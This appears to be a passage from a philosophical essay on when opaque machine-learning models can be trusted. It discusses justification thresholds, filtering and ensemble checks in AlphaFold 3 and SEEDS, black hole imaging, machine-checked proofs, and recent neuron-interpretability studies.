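Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on whether justification has a cut-off. On a threshold view, a belief is justified only if its support reaches a certain level. Goldman's theory is of this kind, since he requires well over half of the beliefs a process produces to be true. On a degree view, a belief has more or less support, with no cut-off, and a partial explanation adds some.

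The difference matters when people combine many outputs. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent, and a researcher uses 100 predicted proteins, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right. Each prediction passes easily. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

A threshold view implies that the researcher is justified in believing each prediction but not in believing all of them together. This is uncomfortable, because believing each one seems to commit the researcher to believing them all. A degree view avoids this problem by tracking how strongly each prediction, and the whole set, is justified, but it leaves open when the researcher may simply state that a protein has a certain shape.

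Stakes cause trouble of another kind. If acting on a correct output gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing costs nothing, then it is worth acting, on average, when the chance *p* that the output is correct satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose someone would gain £100 by hiring a van if their couch fits, and lose £100 if it doesn't. Hiring the van is worthwhile on average only if their imagining is right more than half the time. If a mistake would cost them £1,900, it needs to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. On a degree view, their belief has the same support in both cases, and only the decision changes. If the threshold for justification is fixed, they may be justified in believing that the couch will fit but foolish to act on it. If the threshold rises with the stakes, a more expensive van could make their belief unjustified even though they have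 learned nothing new about the couch.

So far, a partial explanation has no advantage over a good track record, since either could support the same value of *p*. The explanation becomes more useful when conditions change. Imagine a network that answers yes or no and gets 95 out of every 100 cases right. In 60 of those 100 cases, its constraints rule out the wrong answer. It also gets 35 of the other 40 right, but nobody understands why.

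Suppose the network moves to a new hospital, where the constraints are still true and settle the same share of cases. In the worst case, the unexplained part gets all its cases wrong, and the network is right 60 per cent of the time. If the unexplained part does no better than guessing, it gets 20 of the remaining 40 cases in every 100 right, and the network's accuracy is 80 per cent. People who know about the constraints therefore know that accuracy won't fall below 60 per cent, and if they can tell which cases the constraints settle, they can rely on the network in those cases without further tests. The network's 95 per cent score at the old hospital doesn't justify either conclusion on its own.

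On a threshold view with a cut-off of 90 per cent, the network's outputs as a group may lose their justification on the day of the move. On a degree view, the support for them falls, and the hospital can use the network for decisions where a mistake would do little harm while it collects new evidence. But both calculations require constraints that settle the answer in some cases. A constraint that only makes good answers more likely, as a penalty in training may do, does not meet this requirement.

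## What else can make an opaque process trustworthy?

Even when constraints don't settle an answer, people may still be able to check it. They can filter a network's outputs or compare them with the results of other methods, without building laws of physics into the network or learning how it works.

### A reliable procedure around a fallible model

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from a model whose errors they can neither eliminate nor trace. The paper is about hallucinations in generative models, which produce detailed outputs such as the position of every atom in a protein. Rathkopf defines a *hallucination* as an output that misrepresents its subject, that nobody intended as a helpful simplification, and that comes from the model's own activity, not from a mistake in its data.

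He thinks some hallucinations are inevitable because there are far more possible outputs than any training data could settle. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids alone. Engineers also can't find and correct the parameter responsible for an error, because nobody knows what individual parameters represent. This shows that some errors will remain, but not that they will be common.

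His main example is AlphaFold 3, which sometimes predicts a neat, compact structure for stretches of protein that have no stable shape. The developers made this error rarer by adding to the training data predictions from another model, which show such stretches as loose loops. To catch the errors that remain, they have AlphaFold 3 generate many candidate structures and rank them. The ranking includes a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for exposing more of the protein to the surrounding fluid, as loose stretches do. It also uses an error estimate from a part of the network called the confidence head, which the developers trained to predict how far a candidate differs from structures measured in experiments.

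Ranking can help only if at least one candidate is good. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being good, independently of the others, the chance that five candidates include a good one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

If the candidates tend to share the same mistake, it is less likely that any of them is good, and the ranking still has to pick out a good one. The developers found on separate data that the top-ranked structure became more accurate as the number of candidates grew.

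AlphaFold 3 also gives a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, so scientists can use the parts of a structure that score well and treat the rest with caution. On proteins outside the training data, low scores identified the stretches with no stable shape.

We can only partly explain why this procedure is reliable. Chemists know why atoms shouldn't overlap and why disordered stretches are exposed. But the confidence head is as opaque as the rest of the network, and the main reason to trust it is its record in tests. That is enough for Rathkopf, who thinks a scientist can gain knowledge from a reliable workflow without even knowing that it is reliable. Carter would want to know why the confidence head is usually right.

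The weather system SEEDS handles errors differently. Forecasters usually run a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, which takes a lot of computing. SEEDS starts from a few of these forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512, each a complete map of the world's weather. A map may combine temperatures and pressures that are plausible separately but physically impossible together. For example, warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm column has to be taller to produce the same drop in pressure, and a generated map could violate this relationship. The developers admit they can't rule out such maps.

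Rathkopf argues that this does little harm because each map is a small part of the forecast. Suppose ten of the 512 maps are physically impossible. They can change the share of maps that show rain by at most 10/512, or about 2 percentage points, which hardly matters if the share is 30 per cent. But SEEDS is meant partly to estimate the chance of rare events. If five good maps show a cyclone and all ten bad ones do too, the share rises from about 1 per cent to about 3. Rathkopf allows for this by requiring that hallucinations be neither too common nor too closely correlated, but forecasters of rare events need a much stricter version of that requirement.

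The share of maps showing rain can differ from the probability of rain, so the developers of SEEDS corrected for known biases and compared the resulting probabilities with past weather not used in training. To rely on that comparison, meteorologists also need to know which conditions affect the forecasts and whether those conditions will still hold.

Ramón Alvarado objects to computational reliabilism. He argues that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which is generally impossible with deep networks. Rathkopf replies that scientists only need to know *when* it fails and enough about the subject to filter or discount the bad outputs. This is a good reply for proteins and weather, which scientists had studied for decades before these models existed. He acknowledges that scientists may not be able to build a workflow for filtering outputs this way where they lack comparable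 knowledge.

### When other methods agree

Astronomers who photograph black holes have less to check their results against. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but these collect so little of the signal that very different images fit the same data. So the astronomers used several imaging algorithms and compared the results. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the algorithms mostly produced a ring, but its bright spots appeared in different places. The astronomers therefore trusted the ring but not the positions of the spots.

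Machine learning could speed up this work, which has a backlog of several years. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers could use it without being able to interpret it. They propose the following conditions for trusting an opaque method when scientists already have results to compare it with.

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
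- Scientists keep track of biases that come from the way they built it.
- Scientists have tested it in a domain that they have already explored by other means.

In a new domain, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

Their easiest case is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and astronomers used these to train a classifier, which then picked out 2,487 more possible trails. The astronomers confirmed 1,701 (about 68 per cent), so the classifier's output alone would have been a poor reason to believe that any particular trail was real. Nobody needed to know how the classifier worked, because an expert could check each image.

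A failure in cosmology illustrates the need for varied training data. Researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies, and it could predict the density of matter in the whole simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But a network trained on one set of simulations failed on another, and the failure was hard to explain because nobody knew what the networks had learned.

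PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a much sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, does not easily meet the condition about independent methods. Its developers trained it on simulated black holes and used a mass estimate that came partly from the telescope's earlier results. Any agreement between its image and the earlier one would therefore be partly due to how the method was set up. Doboszewski and Elder wouldn't trust details finer than the telescopes can resolve, since no other method can check them.

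The opacity that worries them most comes from simulations rather than machine learning. To interpret the images of Sagittarius A*, astronomers simulate hot plasma moving around a black hole. They tested these simulations against eleven observed facts, and none matched all eleven. Two of the standard simulations matched nine, failing only on how the source varies over time. Six less conventional ones seemed to match everything, but each failed at least one test when astronomers ran it for longer. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement could be wrong, or the numerical method could be at fault, and the astronomers can't tell which.

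Physicists wrote the equations in these simulations, so they know far more about what constrains the simulations than about what constrains a typical deep network. Yet they can't say which features explain the simulations' successes and failures, which is awkward for an account that emphasises constraints. This problem affects the ring itself less, because the algorithms that produced it didn't use the simulations.

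### Evidence about the subject

Emily Sullivan thinks people trying to solve the problem of opacity often overlook what usually matters most, *link uncertainty*, which is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to help us understand. Her paper *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* compares two networks that were trained in roughly the same way and are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs, and the other classifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, but the supposed connection between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial.

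She also argues that a claim needs stronger evidence when being wrong about it would do more harm. People have long justified racism and eugenics with theories that a person's face reveals their character, so she would ask for more evidence before accepting another such theory.

Her account is about whether a model helps people understand something, which is more than Carter needs. But weak links can also make it unsafe to act on a model's output. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The network was the most accurate model the researchers tried, but they had assumed that patients who rarely died in hospital would rarely die at home. A simpler model trained on the same data then predicted a very low risk of death for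 people with asthma. These patients did rarely die, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it.

More tests on hospital records would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction about asthma was true of those records. The researchers needed to know how hospitals treat asthma. They also needed a model they could read, because they noticed the mistake by reading its rule about asthma. External evidence can therefore justify relying on an opaque model, but people may not know which evidence to look for until they see some of what the model has learned.

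### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger check in Lean, a language that accepts a proof only if each step follows by a permitted rule. Lean made OpenAI's 2026 proof about fluids with friction checkable by computer.

Duede and Davey (2024) argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that such a check can even give people *a priori* knowledge, which is knowledge justified without observation or experiment. They start from the Four Colour Theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, because they have to assume that carefully written programs are reliable.

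Tyler Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey follow him. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may remember having already proved a lemma. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, and she is entitled to do so unless she has grounds to doubt her memory. She doesn't treat remembering as an experiment on her brain and infer the lemma from the result. Likewise, Appel and Haken's program carried out reasoning that they understood and could in principle have done themselves.

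By contrast, if a deep network that had learned to recognise four-colourable maps approved all 1,834 cases, its record might be strong evidence for the theorem, but nobody could say what reasoning it had carried out. An opaque system could instead write out a complete formal proof, too long for anyone to read, and a program that people understand could check every step. Duede and Davey conclude that people would then know the theorem a priori, based on the checker rather than on the system that found the proof.

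Someone who sides with Tymoczko could answer that trusting the checker is still trusting a machine. But on either view, nobody has to trust the prover. People still have to trust the core of the checking program, the computer that runs it, and the translation of the theorem into formal language, since the checker would accept a flawless proof of a mistranslated theorem.

This is the clearest case of overcoming a black box without eliminating it. Every proof that passes is valid because each permitted rule leads only from truths to truths. That explains why this particular theorem is true, not just why most outputs are. It also holds for unfamiliar problems, so trust doesn't depend on a good record continuing. The reliable process is the prover and the checker together, since the prover alone might be wrong 99 times out of 100. But people still depend on the prover, because the checker couldn't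 have found the proof. In the couch example, by contrast, someone who works out the answer on paper no longer needs to use their imagination.

Even a checked proof may leave mathematicians unsatisfied, because people may not learn from a long formal proof *why* the theorem is true. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Thurston's view that mathematics ultimately depends on creating and communicating understanding.

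Some outputs are even easier to check than proofs. Take points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of them in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Researchers used a language model to write programs that construct such sets, and one program produced a set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. For any two points *a* and *b*, only one third point could break the rule, namely −(*a* + *b*), counting in threes. So it is enough to go through

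512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816

pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

A predicted protein structure contains no such evidence of its own correctness. Scientists can check that its atoms don't overlap, but many wrong structures also pass that test. To confirm the shape, they have to examine the protein itself, which is the work the prediction was supposed to save. Forecasters can fully check tomorrow's forecast, but only after they have seen tomorrow's weather. Duede and Davey leave open how far scientists could attach similar checkers to opaque systems outside mathematics. The nearest equivalent so far is a proven bound on the error in solving a known equation, and even that supports a prediction only if the equation correctly describes the world.

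### Is the box about to open?

These methods would matter less if people could find out how networks work, which began to look more feasible in 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so they had trained second networks to separate the concepts. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. They could not explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that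 the new figures depend on what counts as one job.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are useful. They gave a second model short descriptions of neurons in a related language model. The second model could use them to tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

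These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, supports the same conclusion as Goodfire's work. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for instance, adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking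 tool called John the Ripper. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

This greatly reduces opacity but is still some way from eliminating it, because 2 per cent of a large network is a lot of neurons, and people would also have to follow how they work together. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92 per cent or so of activations with little effect, but that still left 320 active neurons in each layer for each word or part of a word. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Humphreys called simulations essentially opaque because of the number of steps they involve,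 and describing each step doesn't reduce that number.

The findings may also be harder to repeat in scientific models. People can describe a neuron as being about Colorado because they already have the concept, but a network that predicts protein structures may depend on patterns that nobody has named.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards more immediate uses, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions suggest that people will be relying on partly understood networks for some time, though they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

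### Does it matter where the constraints are?

Machine-checked proofs support Carter's distinction more strongly than any example in the draft. People can explain why the accepted outputs are true even though the system that produced them stays opaque. But nobody has to build a constraint into the prover for this to work. Carter could answer that the rules of logic constrain what the prover and checker *together* can put out. That is fair, but it makes the idea of a constraint much broader than Carter's examples suggest, since those mostly affect how an imagining unfolds or how a network learns.

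How much the inside of the process matters depends on how good the check is. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's outputs are correct, and a check passes a fraction *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the incorrect ones. The odds that an output is correct, given that it passed, are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*.

For a sound proof-checker, *b* is zero, so every proof that passes is correct, even if the prover rarely succeeds. If only one attempt in a thousand is valid, mathematicians may have to wait a long time for a proof, but they have no reason to doubt it once it passes. Constraints that improve the prover save time but don't add to the justification for trusting the proof.

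Most checks on empirical claims let some errors through. Suppose a check passes 90 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If 10 per cent of a model's outputs are correct, an output that passes is as likely to be wrong as right. If constraints inside the model raise that share to 90 per cent, an output that passes has about a 99 per cent chance of being correct.
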